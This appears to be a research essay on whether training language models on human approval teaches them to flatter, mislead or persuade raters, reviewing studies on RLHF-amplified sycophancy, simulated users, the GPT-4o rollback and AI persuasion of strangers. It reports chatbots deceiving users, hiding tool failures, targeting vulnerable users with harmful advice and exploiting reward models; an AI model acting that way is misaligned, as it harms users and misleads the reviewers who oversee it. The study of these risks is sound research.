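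Votes on a single pair of answers are weak evidence of persuasion. If 40 of 100 people choose the false answer, all 40 may have believed it already, or perhaps 10 did and the answer convinced the other 30. Pooling votes from different pairs can provide better evidence. Suppose another 100 people, chosen in the same way, see the same true answer beside a differently written false one, and only 20 choose the false one. The two groups probably began with similar beliefs, so the difference most likely comes from how the false answers were written. With enough votes like these, a reward model could learn what makes a false answer look right, even though nobody asked the raters what they believed beforehand.

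This is a small part of persuadability for a chatbot that talks about politics or personal problems, and it doesn't show whether a new belief will last or whether anyone will act on it. It may be the most important part for a restricted system, whose reviewers mainly have to decide whether a proof or bridge design is sound. Votes reveal the most about it when raters can't check the work.

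## Whether training on approval teaches a system to influence its raters

A reward model may learn what makes a false answer look right, but it only scores answers. Whether that knowledge affects people depends on the model that writes the answers. Some of the behaviors that model learns simply please raters, such as agreeing with them. It could also learn to change what raters believe about an answer, or what they do next, so that they rate the answer more highly.

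### How training multiplies what raters reward

Training on a reward makes some answers more common and others rarer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. They start from the usual objective, the average reward minus the drift penalty. If training meets this objective perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes

new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

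Here r is the answer's reward and β (beta) is the optimisation pressure. β equals 1/τ, where τ is the size of the drift penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, 60% of people choose the reply that agrees with them, which gives agreement a reward 0.41 higher than correction. Suppose the original model agrees in 50 of every 100 replies. At β = 1, each agreeing reply counts 1.5 times as much as a correcting one, so the total weights are 75 and 50, and the trained model agrees 60% of the time. At β = 5, each agreeing reply counts 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as much, and the model agrees about 88% of the time. Strong training therefore makes the model agree far more often than people chose agreement.

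The general result covers any trait that an answer can have:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Here g is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a trait spreads when it is more common among highly rewarded answers. A larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.125 and Z is 1.25, so agreement rises by 0.125/1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

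Before training on approval, a model may sometimes flatter raters, invent a statistic or discourage raters from checking its answer. Training would make any of these behaviors more common if raters rewarded it, even if no developer wanted that.

Training changes a trait's frequency very little if the original model almost never produces the trait. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's original frequency. That product is 0.25 when half of all answers have the trait, but only about 0.0001 when one answer in 10,000 does. With the same reward gap and β = 5, training would raise such a rare trait to about one answer in 1,300. A physics system that hardly ever flatters would therefore stay that way if its raters liked flattery only slightly.

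A strong preference could overcome this. If raters chose the answer with the trait 95% of the time, the reward gap would be about 3, and perfect training at β = 5 would take the trait from one answer in 10,000 to more than 99% of answers. But real training can only reward answers that the model writes. Meta's training run on heart reactions involved about five million answers, so a trick that the model used once in 100 million answers would have had about a 5% chance of appearing.

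Light training can also mislead developers about what heavier training will do. Suppose half of a model's replies correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 99% get a reward of 0, but 1% are so charming that they get a reward of 3. With light training (β = 1), agreement falls from 50% to about 30%. With heavier training (β = 5), the charming replies dominate, and agreement rises to more than 99%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, so a developer who sees flattery falling early in training can't assume that it will keep falling.

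They tested the theory on factual questions with a mistaken suggestion or a challenge from the user added. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on most of the others, and the theory predicts that light training would make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

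As the theory predicted, when best-of-n sampling chose from more answers, the top-scoring answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

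Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from increasing. Developers would subtract a fixed amount from the reward of replies that agree with a user who is wrong. In the 60/40 example, this amount is 0.41, the whole reward gap. The correction would require a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the acting model might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

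Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than other raters do, because they may share any mistake in the prompt. If so, developers could reduce the reward for agreement by having someone else rate the replies.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Most of the flattery in these examples only repeats what people already think. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious kinds of influence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from badly rated ones, then used the updated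 version in the next round.

The experiments used four settings. In the first, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them to do it. In another, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even their most extreme views.

The third setting was a booking service whose tool failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This is the clearest example of influence in the study, because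 the chatbot raised its ratings by changing what users did, but Williams and colleagues describe the setup as unrealistic.

The original chatbot rarely did any of this, except in some of the conversations about trying something harmful, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Training can reach a rare behaviour gradually, so this result need not conflict with the calculation about rare traits. Suppose one reply in 100 mildly encourages a bad idea. Once training has made mild encouragement normal, one reply in 100 encourages the idea strongly. Training can then make strong encouragement common in a second step, even though it might have started at one reply in 10,000. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that their method was good at finding small changes that raised the ratings.

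The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. They report that the result still held when the text did not describe these users as gullible.

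The formula from Shapira and colleagues helps explain why such a small group was enough, because it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate harmful encouragement +1 and the other 98% rate it −1. If the chatbot could not tell the two groups apart, the average rating would be −0.96, and training would remove the encouragement. If the conversation shows which kind of user is present, training can increase encouragement for vulnerable users and reduce it for everyone else.

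A ban on memory would not have prevented this, since the chatbot kept no record of any individual. It had learned from pooled ratings how to treat a kind of user, and it could recognise such users from cues in each new conversation. Restricted systems have some protection when contractors rate their answers, because the system usually knows nothing about the contractor who will read a particular answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only tricks that work on average across the contractors. That protection weakens if the system's users also rate it.

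To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers added safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could have made developers think it was safer than it was. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking one whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

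Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even in the most harmful chatbots. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently from the original. This is probably because general tests contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The main limitation is that all the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad advice, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward such replies. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and, in some of the settings, possibly unethical. The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them.

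Williams and colleagues also found similar changes in several versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained versions of Llama and Qwen to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty simulated people read each pair of messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred.

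El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models. With one training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama, so training for approval does not always make a model less honest. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, the participants chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

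### Tests with real raters

In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena votes raised human evaluators' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points, with almost no gain in accuracy. 76% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model than with the original, so the result isn't explained by a few unusually gullible people. Evaluators used the full three minutes with both models, so they hadn't become lazier.

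When the trained model argued for wrong answers, it invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. Training seems to have made existing bad behaviour more effective, as one would expect if it favours the most convincing answers a model already gives.

In the programming experiment, training made wrong programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The length limit that cut off text may have made programs harder to read by encouraging dense code.

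The missing story text in the question-answering experiment matters for the same reason, since a model that can't work out the right answer gives training few well-supported answers to multiply. Carroll, who worked on the simulations with Williams, also co-wrote the critique that identified this flaw, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

Meta's experiment with heart reactions was more realistic because ordinary users reacted to chatbots in a live product. Han and colleagues found that the version trained hardest on predicted hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%.

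Training on approval got more approval from real people. That isn't necessarily manipulation, since some users may just have enjoyed a friendlier chatbot. The goodbyes were a more doubtful way of getting hearts, because the chatbot was ending conversations that users had not finished. Han and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs or decisions had changed.

A model can also learn to raise its reward without pleasing people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot for social conversation. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In live tests, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9% with version 12, after rising by 18.2% with version 11.

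Version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model rather than learning what worked on users. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Such errors somewhat limit how much influence a system can learn from a fixed reward model, because beyond a certain point it mostly learns the reward model's mistakes. The limit weakens if developers keep collecting new ratings to correct those mistakes, as these developers did.

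### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a major product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after the model became too eager to please. According to the company, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had doubts, but the company trusted users' favourable reactions and completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The sycophancy was clear by Sunday, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

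The update combined the new reward signal from users' thumbs ratings with other changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

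A small change in the balance between two signals can have this effect. Suppose the main signal rewards agreement 0.50 less than correction, while the thumbs signal rewards it 0.41 more. The net difference is −0.09, and a model that starts at 50% agreement would fall to about 39% at β = 5. If other changes reduce the main signal's influence by 30%, its contribution shrinks to −0.35 and the net difference becomes +0.06. Agreement would then rise to about 57%, even though the thumbs signal had not changed.

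The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test based on users' approval, and it fits the theory that training increases whatever behavior raters reward. It doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI didn't report comparing the update with a version trained without that signal. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to predict how individual users would react, since a general habit of agreeing and reassuring could have produced everything OpenAI described.

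### A model of raters, or habits that pay

Suppose a physics system learns to give every result to three decimal places because raters trust precise figures. This could be just a habit that training rewarded and that requires no prediction about anyone. Or the system might use a model of people to decide what to write, predicting how a reader would react to several versions of a report and choosing the one most likely to convince.

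In one sense, both systems contain a model of approval. Rearranging the training formula gives

r = (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Anyone with both the original and the trained model could therefore work out which answers raters prefer, at least if training were perfect. In the 60/40 example at β = 5, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting replies by about 7.6, and ln(7.6)/5 gives the reward gap of 0.41. The trained model contains this information about people even if nothing inside it represents a rater. It remains uncertain whether the system uses such information to predict reactions and plan its answers.

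Some of what models learn from ratings looks like simple habit. Meta's chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, which a model that was good at predicting the user's wishes would be unlikely to do. The simulated therapist treated different users differently, which seems more sophisticated, but it could also have learned a habit of encouraging anyone whose messages contained certain cues, without predicting what that person would think.

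The AI therapist's written reasoning doesn't establish that it planned its replies using a model of the user, though it might suggest this. When Williams and colleagues let the model write private notes before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. But such notes do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers think training may simply have taught it to justify whatever had earned high ratings.

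El and Zou's experiment allows a more direct comparison of two training methods. One had models imitate only the winning messages. The other also had them predict what the simulated audience thought of both messages, which explicitly trains them to model people. On average, the first method raised models' win rates over their untrained versions by 3.2 percentage points in sales, 3.3 in elections and 4.1 on social media. The second raised them by 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0 points, respectively. So most of the improvement came without explicit training in predicting the audience, though models might have learned some of this skill from the winning messages alone.

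Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, also looked for traces of feedback inside trained models. They trained several small language models on human preferences or on a preference for toxic text, then examined them with probes, small programs used to read a particular fact from a model's internal states. The probes distinguished text that the feedback favoured from text that it penalised with at least 99.8% accuracy.

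This doesn't show that the models learned to represent raters from feedback. The texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a language model might represent those differences before it receives any feedback. A stronger test would apply the same probes to each model before and after training on feedback.

The probes did much worse when Marks and colleagues used them to predict degrees of approval. In this experiment, a program rewarded models for positive words, scoring each word by the average of ten people's ratings. The probes usually identified whether a word was positive or negative, but their estimates of its exact score correlated very weakly with the true scores (at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers disabled features related to the task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and did not change in another. Some of the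 features therefore helped to earn reward, but the method can't show how they worked together, and the results can be explained without assuming that the models represented the raters themselves.

A different probe did little better than chance on the misleading programs from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which were written by a model trained for approval. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. The probe may have been measuring the wrong thing. But if training for approval had only given the model a habit of writing code that passes simple tests, there might have been no internal sign of deception to detect.

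Anthropic has described a model that researchers built to seek high scores by exploiting biases in reward models. They tested how its behaviour generalised and concluded that it had adopted this as a goal rather than as a set of separate habits. Because they built the model this way on purpose, it shows that such a goal is possible but not that ordinary training on approval produces one.

To tell the two explanations apart, developers would need to test situations where habit and prediction lead to different answers. They could tell a trained model that its next reader dislikes being agreed with. A model with a fixed habit of agreeing would keep agreeing, while one that was predicting its reader's reaction would start to disagree. Developers could also describe a weakness that no rater had shown during training, such as trusting any result that comes with a diagram, and check whether the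 model exploited it without being asked to. They would need to run both tests on the same model from before it received feedback as well, because it might pass them just from having read a lot about people.

Researchers could learn more by disabling parts of the model. If a single part predicted approval, disabling it should weaken flattery, invented evidence and false confidence together. If these were separate behaviors, disabling one would leave the others mostly intact. Researchers would also need to check that the model could still answer questions correctly, because general damage would weaken all of these behaviors.

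Finding that a restricted system had learned only habits would be partly good news. Habits can exploit only weaknesses that have already led raters to reward an answer, and some would stop working if different people checked the answers. A system that used a human model could find new ways to win over an unfamiliar reviewer. But Garrabrant's rule against reasoning about people depends on inspectors recognising that reasoning, and a system whose habits made wrong results look right could mislead a reviewer without any such reasoning.

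## Whether knowledge of people in general is enough to influence a stranger

If developers wipe a restricted system's memory after every session, every reviewer is a stranger to it. The wipe protects reviewers less if persuasion relies on arguments that work on almost everyone rather than on knowledge of the person.

Suppose a system can defend a bridge design by citing either test data or the record of similar bridges. Test data raises confidence by 10 points out of 100 for half of reviewers and has no effect on the other half, while the record does the reverse. A system that knows which kind of reviewer it faces gains 10 points every time. Without that knowledge it gains 5 on average, so wiping its memory halves its influence. If test data instead raises everyone's confidence by 8 points and the record raises it by 6, the system gains the most by citing test data to everyone, and knowing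 the reviewer adds nothing.

If people differ widely in what persuades them, tailored messages should clearly beat the best general message, and should work better the more the writer knows about the reader. If people react alike, tailoring should add little, and most gains should come from finding strategies that work on everyone.

### General and personalised messages

The simplest test uses written messages that the reader can't answer, so the writer can't learn from the reader's replies. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write thousands of 200-word messages on four political issues. Some people read a message tailored to facts about them, such as their age and politics. Others read one tailored to the wrong facts, or a general message meant to be as persuasive as possible.

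The general messages moved opinions by an average of 6.2 percentage points and the correctly tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring to nine facts worked no better than tailoring to one. On sanctions against China, the general message was clearly stronger (11.9 points versus 7.3).

Messages tailored to the wrong facts about the reader moved people by only 3.1 points, significantly less than the general ones, so people did not respond to every message alike. Messages tailored to the right facts did no better than good general ones.

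Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that training on human feedback may be part of the reason. It can push a model towards the most common view within each group, so that a message tailored to a Democrat, for example, reads like a stereotype. If they are right, pooled feedback makes a model worse at tailoring but leaves its general appeals intact. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one model and one way of instructing it. Critics warned against reading too much into the result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they expected other experiments to find benefits from personalisation.

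*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one. But *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personal data might matter more in a conversation, because the system has more chances to use it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to adopt an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with a control group's.

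The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They put the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used a reward model given the same details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so a system without personal data would keep roughly 95% of its influence.

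Choosing the best general strategy added about five times as much influence as using the personal data. The models followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. When the instructions stressed facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Choosing the best of eight strategies takes at most three bits of information about people in general.

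Even a model with no personal data could read what the person wrote and answer their objections, so the experiment does not show that individual differences are irrelevant. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, and some from having room for more arguments. Wiping the model's memory between sessions would not prevent either one.

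### Evidence that personal data helps

Other studies have found that tailoring helps. Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that political messages matched to people's demographics and politics had a significant advantage, though this depended on the issue. Hackenburg and Margetts describe this research as the most extensive up to that time.

Personality may be a better guide than demographics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to psychological traits influenced attitudes and intended behaviour across seven sub-studies in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found in four studies that political adverts worked better when they matched people's personalities, but the effects were small. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted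 fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people about the targeting did not remove the advantage.

The largest reported effect comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people argued assigned sides in ten-minute online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who lacked it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could have been chance.

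The study does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although those figures seem to show a large effect and the original paper claimed one. *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error in that paper. In a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data, the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. This range is compatible with no benefit or with more than doubling the odds.

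The format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the facts and evidence that worked best in the larger UK experiment. A system that can make only one point may benefit more from knowing which point will appeal to the listener.

These studies suggest that personal data often helps a little and sometimes more. A restricted system without memory would lose some influence over its reviewers, but probably not most of it.

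### Learning persuasion from pooled results

The UK experiment also tested whether a system can learn from many people's reactions how to change other people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o. It learned to model persuadability from how far each person's opinion had moved, whereas an ordinary reward model learns what people approve of.

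During later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. With this method, a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

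Pooled data on changes of opinion can make a system better at persuading people it has never met. The researchers think their method understates the possible gain, because the reward model could choose only among replies that followed the same strategy. The share of accurate claims from the open models also fell by 2.2 percentage points. This looks like a side effect, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

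The result does not show that approval ratings would have had the same effect, since those ratings don't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. The closest evidence on approval ratings is still the flawed experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained a model on Chatbot Arena votes.

The small model also didn't need ratings to move opinions by 6 points in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained it to converse using 100,000 example dialogues. Like every model in these experiments, it had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, so the results can't show how much of any model's persuasiveness came from ratings.

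### Persuasion through the volume of facts

AI systems now persuade strangers better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could earn cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

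The AI's advantage held on all ten issues and was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics. A single general strategy therefore worked better on most kinds of people than what the human persuaders did. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

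The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it had beaten them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

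This is a problem for restricted systems, because a system can supply a great many facts without understanding people. An AI that knows a lot about metals could overwhelm a reviewer with claims about them. All it would need to have learned about people is that they find more facts more convincing, and it could pick that up as a habit.

Engineers checking a bridge design may be harder to sway than survey participants discussing policy for 14 minutes, because they have more time and can test the claims. Developers could also limit the length of a system's reports and how quickly it replies, whatever the system knows about people. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, since even with those limits the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by almost 10 points.

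The same experiment suggests how approval ratings might teach this kind of persuasion. People who heard more claims tended to feel that they had learned more, and this was as true of inaccurate claims as of accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Raters who reward informative answers might reward false claims along with true ones, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to make many claims of both kinds. The researchers did not test this by training a model on the ratings.

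### How far the effects reach

The effects fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Fading matters less when a reviewer makes a single decision shortly after reading a report, because the decision may be carried out before the reviewer's doubts return.

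What influences people also differs between populations. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Americans and Britons responded fairly similarly, and most of the significant differences were between them and the Indian participants. The researchers warned against assuming that results from one region apply to another. A system that learned from one country's raters might therefore have less influence over reviewers elsewhere.

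Long contact with someone does not guarantee influence either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people one of three versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two behaved normally, but one was followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

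Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert chatbot had the advantage of information about which view to attack, but it had to wait for the topic to come up. The experiment shows that a system can influence opinion far more in one focused conversation than through two months of occasional remarks. It doesn't isolate the value of personal knowledge, because the two approaches also differed in how openly and how much they argued.

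Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is more reassuring about elections than about reviewers, whose job is to read the system's arguments and decide whether to accept them.

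### Predicting people the system has never met

A system can also use general knowledge to predict what a newcomer will choose, which is different from changing their mind. The best-known test used Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment it also beat models that psychologists had designed for the task.

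Critics reply that good predictions don't show that Centaur understands people or even the tasks. Some removed the task instructions and found that it could still predict many choices well, so it may have relied partly on patterns such as a tendency to repeat earlier answers. Centaur's input also included each person's previous choices in the session, so its success shows what a system can do with general knowledge plus a short record of the individual, not with general knowledge alone.

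A few choices can be enough to predict what a stranger will prefer if the system has already learned how people tend to differ. Suppose that 60% of people choose a chatbot response that agrees with them nine times out of ten, while the other 40% do so only one time in ten. A newcomer has a 60% chance of belonging to the first group. That probability rises to 93% after they choose agreement once, and to 99% after they choose it again. The system can then estimate an 89% chance that they will choose it a third time. A system without information about the two groups, which began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, would estimate 75%.

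The benefit is larger when tastes are correlated. If people who want agreement also tend to trust confident wording, two choices about agreement help the system predict how the newcomer will react to confident wording, even though it has no data on how they judge it.

One vote per person can't reveal those groups, as the example of 10,000 people showed. To learn about them, the system needs several choices from each person, or clues in the conversation about what kind of person is choosing. The usual reward model ignores which rater made each choice, so it learns less about how people differ than it could from the same records.

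### Ten dimensions and twenty choices

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested how much a set of shared dimensions helps a system learn one person's tastes. In one experiment, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices.

A computer describes each option with 4,096 numbers, so two films differ in thousands of ways at once. Twenty choices carry at most 20 bits of information, far too little to work out how much a person cares about each difference. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices.

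To narrow this down, the researchers asked a language model for reasons to pick each option. The model then grouped the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action for films, or privacy and tradition for dilemmas. It compared pairs of options on each dimension, and a program used those comparisons to find the matching direction among the 4,096 numbers. The only thing left to learn about a newcomer was ten weights, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

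P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀)))

Here u₁ is how much more of the first dimension option A has than option B, and θ₁ (theta) is how much this person values that dimension. If someone's weights are 1.5 for emotional depth and −0.5 for action, and film A has one more unit of each than film B, the sum is 1, which gives a 73% chance that they will choose film A.

The researchers compared these dimensions with ten random directions, which also left ten weights to learn. Among people who only made choices, the meaningful dimensions improved prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas (153 people) and 6.8 for films (152 people). As the choices accumulated, accuracy kept rising with the meaningful dimensions but levelled off with the random directions.

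After each choice, other participants could correct what the model had inferred about them. For dilemmas, this added another 2.3 or 4.5 points, depending on the correction method. For films, one method added 2.6 points and the other had no detectable effect. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

Half of the dilemma sessions took less than about 14 minutes, and half of the film sessions took less than about 10. Wiping a system's memory therefore gives limited protection, because the system may be able to relearn some of a person's tastes within one conversation. The simulated chatbot that singled out the vulnerable 2% of users did something similar from cues in the text. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects a report gives a restricted system much less to learn from, especially if the system can't revise the report in response.

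The experiment does not show how much a person's own record adds to knowledge of the average person, because random directions are a weak baseline. The record may add little for chatbot answers, since personal histories improved the predictions in *What's In My Human Feedback?* by only about 1%. Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced dimensions for chatbot answers, but these captured only 6% of the variation among answers, and the researchers did not test them on people. Neither experiment involved trying to change anyone's mind. Knowing that someone values privacy might help a system choose an argument, but the experiments on tailored messages suggest that it would often help only a little.

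The researchers found the dimensions in a language model's explanations, without needing pooled ratings. A developer could stop a reward model from learning how raters differ by discarding the record of which choices came from the same person. But a model trained on a wide range of text may already have learned the main ways in which people differ, and may need only a few choices from a new person to estimate where that person falls on each dimension.

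## What feedback adds to human writing, and whether the route can be closed

A model trained on novels, sales manuals, advice columns and forum arguments learns a good deal about persuasion before anyone rates its answers. If most of what it learns about people comes from text, removing the ratings will leave most of it intact. Researchers can estimate what ratings add by comparing a base model with the assistant developers made from it.

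### What a base model already knows

Base models usually predict people's behaviour better than assistants do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. It measures how much probability each model gave to what the participant did. The base model beat its post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

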